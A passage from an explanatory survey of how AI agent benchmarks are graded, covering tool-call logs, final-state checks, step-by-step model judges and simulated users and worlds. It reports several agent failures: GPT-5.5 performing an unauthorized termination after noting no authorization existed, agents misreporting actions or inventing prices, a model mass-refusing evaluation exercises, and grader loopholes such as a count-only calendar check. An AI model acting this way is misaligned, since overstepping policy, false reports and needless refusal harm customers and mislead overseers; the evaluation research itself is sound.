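Builders can remove the limit by making the world record every tool call. The world then stores the pair (sₜ, Lₜ), where Lₜ is the list of all calls up to step t. Agent A's final list has one entry and agent B's has three, so their final states differ and a grader can score them differently.

No tool needs to read this list, so it does not affect what happens next in the shop. Builders who store only what the simulation needs will leave it out, so they have to add it specifically for grading.

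The log is useful only if the agent can't edit it. StuLife's email log meets this requirement because agents have no tool for deleting messages. The world should also record who made each call, without relying on what the agent says about itself or on display names, which an agent may be able to change. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) follows this rule in a benchmark where agents check the identity of bank customers. The environment logs the tool, the arguments, a digest of the result and the component that made the call, and no component can fill in its own name.

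If the state includes a log, the grader can no longer require the whole state to equal one expected state, because a single extra lookup would change the log and fail the trial. Graders that demanded a fixed sequence of tools had the same problem. The grader should compare the ordinary records as before and apply separate rules to the log. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses both a snapshot of the final database and a record of the agents' actions. Researchers can repeat its access checks on the saved record without running the agents again.

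### Writing rules for a log

Suppose the shop also requires a manager's approval before each refund and wants Clara to have her money by noon. Agent B's log might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | refund(502) | Done |
| 2 | 10:04 | reverse_refund(502) | Done |
| 3 | 10:09 | request_approval(501) | Approved |
| 4 | 10:11 | refund(501) | Done |

"Never X", "X before Y" and "X by noon" are each a short search through these entries:

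```
never(X):       no entry e satisfies X(e)

before(X, Y):   for every entry e that satisfies Y(e),
                an earlier entry d satisfies X(d)
                and concerns the same order as e

by(X, t):       some entry e satisfies X(e), and e.time <= t
```

Entry 1 breaks the rule "never refund an order other than 501". It also breaks "approval before refund", because nobody had approved a refund for order 502, although entry 4 on its own would satisfy the approval rule. "Refund order 501 by noon" passes at 10:11.

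Small details in these definitions matter. If `before` did not require both entries to concern the same order, an agent could get approval for Clara's refund and then use it for David's. X should mean an approval the manager granted, since an agent can request one and ignore the refusal. For "never X", the builder has to decide whether a call counts if the tool blocked it. The rule also has to cover every tool that could have the same effect, because a rule about `refund` alone won't catch an agent that changes the payment table with its own code.

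An agent that does nothing passes `never` and `before`, since it makes no forbidden call and no call that needs an earlier one. An agent that refunds Clara at 10:11 and reverses the refund at 15:00 still passes `by`. The rules therefore supplement the check on the final records.

Some rules depend on the state at the moment of the call. Suppose the shop forbids refunds while a payment dispute is open. If the agent refunds Clara at 10:11 and her dispute closes at 11:00, the final state shows only a closed dispute. Li and Wang's grader handles such rules by replaying the logged calls in a fresh copy of the world and checking each condition just before the relevant call, which works only because their world is deterministic.

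Deadlines need a simulated clock, and whether an agent meets them can depend on how that clock counts its thinking time.

None of these rules prescribes a complete sequence of calls. The review instructions in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which describes a method for extending agent benchmarks, similarly allow independent lookups in any order but treat a missing prerequisite as a critical fault.

### HANDBOOK.md: forbidden actions as forbidden outcomes

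*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents follow long company policies. Its 65 tasks are set in ten invented companies. In each task, the agent gets an ordinary request, such as dealing with the day's emails, and has to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The handbook's names, limits and procedures differ from task to task, so an agent can't rely on a handbook it has seen before.

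The grader applies 824 programmatic criteria to the final files and to the final state of simulated services such as email, chat and calendars. Of these, 592 require something to be present and 232 require something to be absent. A trial passes only if it meets all of its criteria, nearly 13 on average.

In some of the tasks, the builders set up the world so that a check on the final state can test a rule about order. Under one handbook, nobody may start an involuntary termination without written authorization from either of two named people. In the task, a vice president who is neither of them orders the dismissal of an employee, and no valid authorization exists. Any termination would therefore break the rule, so the grader only has to look for the prohibited ticket. GPT-5.5 carried out the termination in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one, it searched for the authorization,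 noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway.

This design can't detect that an agent acted too early if it received the authorization later, because the final state would contain both a ticket and an authorization, as it would if the agent had waited.

In another task, the check on side effects is too coarse. The agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events, and one criterion requires exactly 286 events at the end. Panavas and colleagues write that the criteria allow no other change, but the published check only counts events, and none of the task's other criteria covers the existing meetings. An agent could move one of them to another day, or delete one and add a stray event, and still pass. Comparing the 283 original events field by field would catch both changes, but not an event that the agent created and then deleted.

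The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, passed 36.2% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model from another developer, at 23.5%. Allowing one failed criterion per trial raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%, so many failed trials missed only one criterion. Panavas and colleagues argue against this leniency because the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold, which a company can't treat as a detail. The scores don't show how often agents did something forbidden and how often they left work undone, because they combine both types of criteria.

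### ORGWorld: a working day with deadlines

*ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026) adds timing to these requirements. Each of its 56 simulated companies runs for one nine-hour workday, with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments, and only the colleagues can complete the project's subtasks. It has to ask them for help early enough and change its priorities as new events arrive during the day.

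Programs check the business outcomes, the prohibited actions and the time limits. A workday counts as solved only if the agent has met every responsibility and no prohibited action has occurred. If refunding the wrong customer were prohibited, agent B would fail the workday even if it reversed the refund.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. If each model tried each day once, the 14-point difference between the top two has a standard error of about 9 points, so their order is uncertain. Their lead over the 13 weakest models is far too large to be due to chance. The scores are not comparable with those on HANDBOOK.md, where the tasks are different and the strongest entrant was an older Claude model.

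### What a log of tool calls leaves out

A log shows that an agent looked something up, but not how it interpreted the result. In one HANDBOOK.md task, expenses above $5,000 need a manager's approval, and a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the expense, found the approval message and looked up five people's profiles, then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. A grading rule that required the agent to look up the approver before clearing the expense would have passed this trial. The mistake is visible only in the agent's reasoning and in the outcome.

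When several agents share a task, the cause of an error can also lie outside the calls. Li and Wang had an orchestrator delegate work to subagents that reported back in writing. When the subagents ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model, and the decisive fact had to pass through two handoffs, the reports lost it in 22 of the 26 trials in which an agent had found it. Someone reading the log would attribute the mistake to the agent that made the final call, although the agent that wrote the incomplete report had caused it.

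Statements to the customer may not appear in the log. *HINTBench* (2026) lists typical agent faults, including skipping a check before an irreversible step, taking steps in the wrong order, and reporting success after an error. A grader can detect the first two from the log, but also needs the agent's message to detect the false report.

Such statements account for many of the violations reported in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), a study of customer service. The study used GPT-5 to review τ-bench trials by three models for breaches of policy, false statements and neglected requests. Of the trials that the benchmark had scored as successes, between 27% and 78% contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of retail or airline task. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own measure (68%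 against 61%), but lower when a success also had to be free of violations (16% against 27%).

In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations. In most of the others, the agent misstated a rule, invented a price or claimed to have done something it hadn't. Checking only the tool calls would have missed these statements. Cao and colleagues disqualify a trial for any violation, and a misquoted rule counts as much as an unauthorized refund, so the 78% figure is not a rate of serious misconduct.

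A log of tool calls also does not record tone. Tone made no difference in this study because all three models received perfect marks for it, but a grader would need to read the messages to assess it.

### GroundEval and the evidence behind an answer

An agent can also skip a check and be right by luck. In a HANDBOOK.md task about medical billing, the handbook allows a claim only if the laboratory result is less than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the claim without opening the result, which was one day too old, and the trial failed. If the laboratory had taken the sample a week later, the same actions would have produced the correct final state.

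Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, a framework released in June, proposes scoring such conduct by fixed rules. An agent answers questions about a company's records, and a program logs everything it searches for and fetches. A person reviews a "contract" for the test, which states what the agent must check and which records are out of bounds. There are three types of question:

- Could a certain employee have known something on a certain date? Records that the employee had no right to see, or that somebody created later, are out of bounds.
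- Did an expected event fail to happen? The agent has to look where a record of it would be before it answers no.
- Would an outcome have changed without an earlier event? The agent has to find evidence of both events and of the link between them.

Each run gets an answer score A and a path score P, both from 0 to 1. If v is the share of violations among the agent's calls, the total is

(w_A × A + w_P × P) × (1 − v)².

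The answer and the path are weighted 0.4 and 0.6 for questions about what somebody could have known, 0.3 and 0.7 for questions about missing events, and 0.5 each for the remaining type. An agent with perfect answer and path scores but violations in a quarter of its calls gets 0.75², or 0.56.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. One question asked whether anyone had created a certain page in the company's documentation on March 2. The page existed, but the agent never fetched it and answered that it didn't exist. The agent got an answer score of 0 and a path score of 0.273, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two language models used as judges gave the same answer 0.9 and 0.85.

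The example shows that a fluent answer can mislead a judge, but it provides little evidence that checking the path is useful. The judges had only the question and the agent's answer, while GroundEval also had the correct answer. Any grader with the correct answer would have failed the agent without looking at its searches. The agent's answer was wrong or almost entirely wrong in all three cases that Flynt describes in detail, so none shows a correct answer that rests on improper evidence, the main problem the framework is meant to detect.

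The overall results don't fill this gap. On questions about missing events, the agent's average answer score was 0.36 with access to the records and 0.49 without them. An agent that is wrong this often gives few correct answers whose evidence can be examined.

### Is the path part of the answer?

Flynt's central claim is that "the evidence path is part of the answer", meaning that an answer is incorrect if the agent could not properly have reached it. This is convincing when the agent does harm or breaks a rule in reaching the answer. If an agent reads a confidential sales record to answer an engineer's question, the breach has happened whether or not the answer is right, and checking the answer cannot detect it. The same applies when an agent issues a refund without approval.

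The case for checking the agent's path is weaker when the path only serves as evidence of reliability. An agent that reports a document missing without searching for it will be right whenever the document doesn't exist. A builder can expose this fault by making the document exist in half the tasks and grading only the answers. Checking the path finds the fault in fewer trials, which helps when each trial is expensive.

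The main objection to rules about an agent's path is that they reject valid solutions. Flynt replies that a contract states limits and required checks but leaves the order of steps to the agent. This prevents the worst cases, but a required check can still be unnecessary. In the documentation-page example, the contract listed eleven records to search. An agent could have settled the question by fetching only the right page, but it would still have lost points on a score for covering the whole list.

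The limits can be wrong too. One question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a discussion between two colleagues. The agent read meeting transcripts that Patty's role had no access to, and the program recorded seven violations. This is a breach if the agent is acting with Patty's permissions. But an auditor with wider permissions could properly read them to establish what was discussed, and then conclude that Patty could not have known. The log would be the same in both cases, so the task has to state whose permissions apply.

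Such checks are more likely to raise a false alarm in longer trials. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance that a reviewer wrongly flags a compliant trial of n calls as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if each call has an independent chance p of a false alarm. With p = 2%, the chance is 26% for a trial of 15 calls. Even with p = 0.1%, a reviewer would flag 86% of compliant trials of 2,000 calls. A fixed rule's errors are not independent, because it makes the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. This makes a bad rule easier to find and repair, but until somebody repairs it, it fails every agent that takes the valid step it forbids.

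A builder should therefore write a rule about the agent's path only where the client would object to that path even if the result were right, and should test the rule before using it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which grades coding agents under security policies, describes a suitable audit. The researchers first look for a reference solution that completes each task under the strictest policy, because a policy can forbid something the task requires. They then review every trial that the grader marked as failed even though the agent had reached the stated goal. If a check was too narrow, the only change they allow is to broaden it. They apply the broader version at every policy level and keep the original results for comparison.

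## Grading the transcript

Rules over a log of tool calls already grade part of the transcript. A language model can read the rest, including the agent's reasoning and its messages to the user, and decide whether the agent did the job properly. Researchers call such a model a judge. Transcript graders come in four main kinds, which differ in the evidence they have:

- A rule checker is ordinary code that searches the tool calls, their arguments and their results.
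- A reply-only judge is a model that reads the user's request and the agent's final reply.
- A step judge is a model that reads every step of the trial.
- A judge with access to the world reads the steps and can also call tools to inspect the final state.

Write V(h) for the part of a trial's history h that a grader reads. For any two trials,

if V(h) = V(h′), then P(pass | h) = P(pass | h′).

Final-state graders have the same kind of limit. The formula uses probabilities because a model may give different verdicts on the same text.

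A judge that sees only the agent's replies can't tell whether an agent that promised a hotel guest a quiet room changed the booking, but one that sees each step can. Only a judge with access to the world can detect a change that no tool reported, such as the release of a meeting room. A rule checker doesn't read prose, so it misses false statements to the customer.

### Faults planted at known steps

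Researchers normally test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, who also make mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) instead constructed trials that needed no human labels. The world is the refund desk of an online shop, with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then either refunds the exact authorised amount or escalates the case, and its reply may state only what the tools' responses support. The refund tool still works, without an error, if the agent skips the eligibility check.

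A script that follows the procedure perfectly produced 100 clean runs. A second program took correct runs, made one edit to each, and replayed the tool calls in a fresh copy of the deterministic world. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults. A faulty run's clean parent is the correct run it was made from. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, then graded all 400 runs as a reply-only judge and again as a step judge. The table shows how many runs each grader flagged as faulty.

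| Fault | Reply changed? | Rule checker | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded more than the authorised amount | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before acting | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
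| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge can't have detected any of the first four faults, even though its recall on them (the share of faulty runs it flagged) was 34% to 76%. Those faults leave the reply byte-for-byte identical to the clean parent's, so the judge received the same text for both runs. It gave the same verdict on both in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare.

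The judge flagged these runs because it treated correct replies as wrong. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee deducted, 10 of 16 orders the shop had already refunded, and none of the other 50. The recall for each fault depends on the situations in which it can occur. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund too much, only when a refund is due, and the judge flagged most replies in those cases. The two faults with a recall of 34% occur in every situation.

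### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract the judge's flag rate on the clean parents. Paired discrimination, written Δ, is

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

In an invented example, five of ten clean runs end in a refund and five in a refusal. A judge that sees only the replies flags four of the refunds and none of the refusals. A program then plants a skipped check in the five refund runs and a wrong lookup in all ten, without changing any reply.

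| Judge and fault | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge, skipped check | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 |
| Reply-only judge, wrong lookup | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 |
| Step judge, wrong lookup | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.80 |

The reply-only judge appears to be twice as good at finding skipped checks as wrong lookups, but it detects neither.

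In the real experiment, the reply-only judge had a recall of 61% over all six faults. Its Δ was only 0.16, all of it from the two faults that change the reply. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that Mohammadi also told to check every step, had the highest recall, 99%. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, and its Δ was about zero.

Researchers sometimes calculate recall separately for harmful faults, which led to the wrong outcome (here a wrong refund or a missing escalation), and harmless ones. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the harmful faults and 45% of the harmless ones, which makes it look good at finding harmful mistakes. The corresponding values of Δ are 0.39 and 0.05. The judge had no way of detecting more than half of the harmful faults it flagged.

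### What the step judge caught and missed

When Qwen2.5 14B was given the steps and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, so its Δ on these faults was 1.00. However, 100 clean runs are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of a company's cases were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would make about 40% of the judge's flags wrong.

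The step judge was poor at checking the reply against the evidence. The injected promises used four fixed sentences. The judge flagged an apology with a €10 voucher all eight times it occurred, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that was not in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without helping, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

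Mohammadi also tested whether the gain came from the extra evidence or from the instruction to check each step, and found that the judge needed the evidence but used less of it without the instruction. When the judge saw all the steps but was asked to grade only the reply, its Δ on the same 200 faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund made without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 wrong lookups.

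The rule checker caught every fault its eight rules covered but none of the other two types. Mohammadi tried a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of calls. It caught every wrong lookup and raised no false alarms on the clean scripted runs. But when a model ran the desk in place of the script, the rule flagged 27 of 47 episodes that the other eight rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated twice.

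The tests used only two small models as judges, and stronger ones would probably catch more invented promises. But the zero for a reply-only judge holds for any model, because it follows from what the judge is shown.

### OSWorld-Pro: judging long trials step by step

The refund script takes only six steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer trials, averaging 55 steps, in which an agent operates a Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. The 305 tasks have 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. In one task, the agent builds a spreadsheet with a chart, then a report that uses its figures, then a presentation that includes the chart.

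For every step, a human annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's work. This took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. The judge received the whole trial in a single request, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and a screenshot for every step.

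The next table compares the reviewers and the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, with the annotators' labels. The measure is based on F1, which combines precision P (the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right) with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 computes this separately for each possible label and averages the results.

| Judgment about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
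|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it targets | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising when the agent had completed a subgoal, but much worse at recognising when it couldn't. On whether each subgoal was complete at the end, the judge agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time and the reviewers 95.6%. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps, while the judge did so in only 5.1%.

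Judging all 305 trials cost about $250, or 82 cents per trial. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged them for about $15 and still got 91.2% of the subgoals right. Only the GPT-5.6 models could accept requests with hundreds of screenshots.

Subgoals also show partial progress when an agent fails before it has produced a file to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade 14 models on the benchmark, including these four:

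| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

The four models scored almost the same on whole tasks, and with one run per model their order could be due to chance. The GPT-5.6 models completed more subgoals, which suggests that they had less left to do when they failed. But the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured models from its own family. It ranked four Claude models above itself on whole tasks, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues found reassuring, but an unbiased judge might have put them further ahead. Human labels for a sample of each model's trials would show whether the judge was biased.

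Whole-task scores are also less certain than the 94.1% agreement suggests. If the judge's errors were independent, about 42% of tasks with nine subgoals would contain at least one misjudged subgoal (1 − 0.941⁹ = 0.42). Many of these errors wouldn't change the task's result, but a single subgoal wrongly marked incomplete would fail a successful trial.

The step labels are more useful for finding out what went wrong. MiniMax M3 often missed the intended button, so only 39% of its clicks made progress, compared with 89% of Claude Opus 5's. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions but completed every subgoal, so a check on the final files would have given that trial full marks.

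### Judges that lean towards passing or failing

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 trials in which agents operated Android phones, and had two to four people label each as a success or a failure. They tested six judging methods with five models each. Some methods used only the last screenshot, while others used a text description of the screen or a list of subgoals. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, though two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. A simple method that gave the judge 48 screenshots from across the trial performed best with three of the five models. The human labellers agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

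The researchers examined trials that at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks had misjudged.

| Model used as judge | Trials misjudged | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 78 | 71 | 7 |

When GPT-5 mini wrongly failed a trial, it had often relied on the last screenshot. If an agent completed the task and then returned to the home screen, the evidence was in the middle of the trial. In other cases, the change wasn't visible in any screenshot. The trials Qwen wrongly passed were mostly ones where the agent hadn't finished the work or had overlooked a condition, such as by choosing a parking lot that wasn't the nearest. Both models also passed trials because the screen looked right, without checking the answer.

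These mistakes affect rankings. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a list of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark.

The researchers also compared judges with a program that checks the phone's state, using 205 trials from the benchmark AndroidWorld. The program disagreed with the human labels in 11 trials, the best judge in 16 and two other judges in 23 each. The five-trial difference between the program and the best judge could easily be chance. The gap was larger when the researchers used the same graders to reward a model during training. Training magnifies a grader's errors because the model learns to repeat whatever the grader rewards. The model's best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with the state checker and 45.4% with the best judge.

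### AJ-Bench: letting the judge look at the world

A judge that can query the final state doesn't have to infer it from screenshots or from what the agent wrote. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on 155 tasks and 516 trials involving web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild each trial's final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. Replaying requires a deterministic world, so they removed office tasks whose results varied between replays.

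Giving the judge tools raised average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 with GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2. On presentation tasks the gain was 31 points with GPT-5 mini and 25 with DeepSeek, but on database tasks it was only 2 and 6. This is probably because a judge can largely tell what a database command did by reading it, but can tell little about the resulting slide from the coordinates of a click. Allowing the judge more queries also helped, but more reasoning did not always help.

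F1 flatters a judge in the same way as recall. If half the trials are successes, a judge that passes everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667, or 66.7 on the scale used here.

GPT-5 mini's score of 67.3 on the database trials, which are roughly balanced, is therefore almost no evidence that it can judge them, even with tools. Shi and colleagues also write that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools.

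For the file and database tasks, existing programs checked the final state to produce the correct labels, which people then reviewed. A judge with tools is most useful where nobody has written such a program. The judge still has to choose the right queries, and it can't recover anything that is missing from both the transcript and the world.

### Reading transcripts to check the benchmark

Transcripts are also valuable when another grader produces the score. A final state shows that an agent failed but rarely why, and some reasons for failure make the score meaningless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025). Nine models had attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. In these exercises, an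 agent has to find and submit a hidden string of text.

The researchers read a sample of failed attempts, then measured how common the problems were. For one model, identified only as B4, about 30% of attempts formed an odd cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long. In these, 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the grader recorded the refusals as wrong answers. B4's pass rate was therefore a poor measure of whether it could have done those exercises, which is a serious problem for a test meant to measure dangerous abilities.

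Other models gave up. One stopped using its tools and wrote long farewell messages, including one that began "My dearest friend". AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the same work, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. Better prompts might have raised these models' scores, but AISI didn't rerun the exercises to find out.

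The researchers found the most serious fault, B4's refusals, with the cheapest methods. A plot of transcript lengths revealed the refusals, and a keyword search confirmed them. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check each message for statements such as "the task can't be solved". This cost about £30 per statement for 90 long transcripts, so checking all 6,390 at the same rate would cost about £2,100 per statement. They checked GPT-4.1's answers only by looking at a few examples. AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts.

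Transcripts can also show that the task or the agent harness is broken. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a model rate each transcript from 0, for no sign of trouble with tools or services, to 3, for a fault that caused the agent to fail. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a worse fault in an agent supplied with τ-bench. The examples in its prompt included tasks from the benchmark. The researchers found this in the transcripts after testing the agent, and removed its results. A check on the final database couldn't have detected the leak, because the answers that passed were correct.

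A judge that looks for such faults can be given more information than one that scores the agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives its reviewer models the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, so they can look for a mismatch, such as a pass that the agent achieved by some other route. The agent's reasoning also helps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's intentions often appear there before any action reflects them.

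### Final state and transcript side by side

| | Final state | Transcript: fixed rules | Transcript: model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | The world's records before and after the trial | Tool calls, arguments and results | Messages, tool calls and responses, sometimes with reasoning or screenshots |
| Repeatability | Same score every time for the same saved states | Same score every time for the same log | Can change with the model, its instructions and the software that runs it |
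| Cost | Code for each task, then almost nothing per trial | Code for each policy, then almost nothing per trial | Little code, but a charge for every trial and human labels to test the judge |
| Typical false passes | Skipped checks, mistakes the agent reversed, false statements to the user | Faults without a rule, false statements to the user | Plausible false claims, overlooked conditions, changes that no tool reported |
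| Typical false fails | Good solutions the builder didn't foresee, harmless differences in wording | Valid extra steps or a valid different order | Success that isn't visible at the end, unfamiliar but valid results |

Mohammadi's experiment shows how much model judges can differ in repeatability. An October rerun used the same model and prompts at temperature 0, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The step judge gave the same verdict as before on 392 of the 400 runs, while the reply-only judge did so on 289. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its Δ was zero both times.

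In the same experiment, 125 of the 300 planted faults led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation. A final-state check would have caught only those. The step judge caught 257 faults, and the two together would have caught 259. The remaining 41 were all invented promises.

The results differed when Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B run the refund desk itself for 60 episodes. The rule checker and an outcome check found faults in 13 episodes, ten of which had the wrong outcome. The step judge flagged only six of the 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. At least four of those seven ended with the wrong outcome, so a final-state check would have caught them.

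## When a language model plays the world or infers its state

In the refund desk example, a final-state check could expose an agent's false report because a program kept the shop's records. Such programs take time to write, so some builders have a language model do part of the program's job instead. As the model does more of that job, less of the world is coded and deterministic.

| What the model does | What the builder gives up | What the builder gains |
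|---|---|---|
| Plays the user | Determinism of the conversation, though not of the database | A user who responds to what the agent says |
| Writes the tool responses | Determinism of the world, and any guarantee that its state persists | Worlds that nobody has programmed |
| Infers the final state | A record that is independent of the transcript, which weakens the separation of world and grading | Scores based on a state, without a database |

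### A model plays the user

In τ-bench and ThinkingBox, a model plays only the customer, and code runs the database. The conversation varies, which changes the information the agent has when it acts.

The choice of model to play the user can change an agent's score as much as the choice of agent. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and tried seven models as the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4%, with GPT-5.4 mini as the user, to 79.6%. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range would be half as wide, with a low of 72.0%.

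Simulated users also break their instructions without affecting the result, as they did in 24.4% of the successful trials, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask. Such disclosures changed the success rate by only about four points on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful trials, so the test had become easier in a way that the final state doesn't show.

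The true rate of broken instructions may be higher, because a language model wrote and applied the criteria. In the telecom tasks, where users can change settings on their own phones, a program found 54 trials in which the user had failed to make a required change. The language model had passed 23 of those trials on every criterion.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, while the figures for GPT-4o were 1% and 49%. People also gave fewer details at once and complained more when something went wrong. Describing such differences in the prompt made GPT-5 mini less like a human customer overall.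 *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that τ-bench results depend on which model plays the user, and that results with simulated users can be a poor measure of how hard a task is with people.

All three studies held the agent fixed and varied the user. They show that simulated users change an agent's scores, but they don't test whether simulated users would change how agents rank. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with human users to see whether the ranking holds.

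### A model writes the tool responses

In *OccuBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write the tool responses too. The benchmark's 100 scenarios include emergency triage, nuclear reactor monitoring and customs processing, for which few public test environments exist. The researchers can also make the tools return errors or incomplete data.

A world simulated by a language model is not deterministic, because the model may answer the same request differently each time. Its state also may not persist, because unless the builder stores it separately, the model has to reconstruct it from the conversation before every response. Hu and colleagues found that a strong agent is not necessarily a strong simulator, and that the reliability of the evaluation depends heavily on the simulator.

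*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) measures how well language models simulate an environment. The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 simulated environments. In each sample, the model gets the complete state, a tool call and the tool's code, and has to predict both the response and every change to the state. A program runs the same code to compute the correct answer.

The table shows how often the predicted state was entirely right, as a range over seven models without extended reasoning. The last column comes from a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes.

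| Changes to the state | 400-sample benchmark | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Accuracy falls steeply but unevenly as calls make more changes. Some calls with many changes are easy because they repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Extended reasoning raised the best overall score only from 42.3% to 43.5%.

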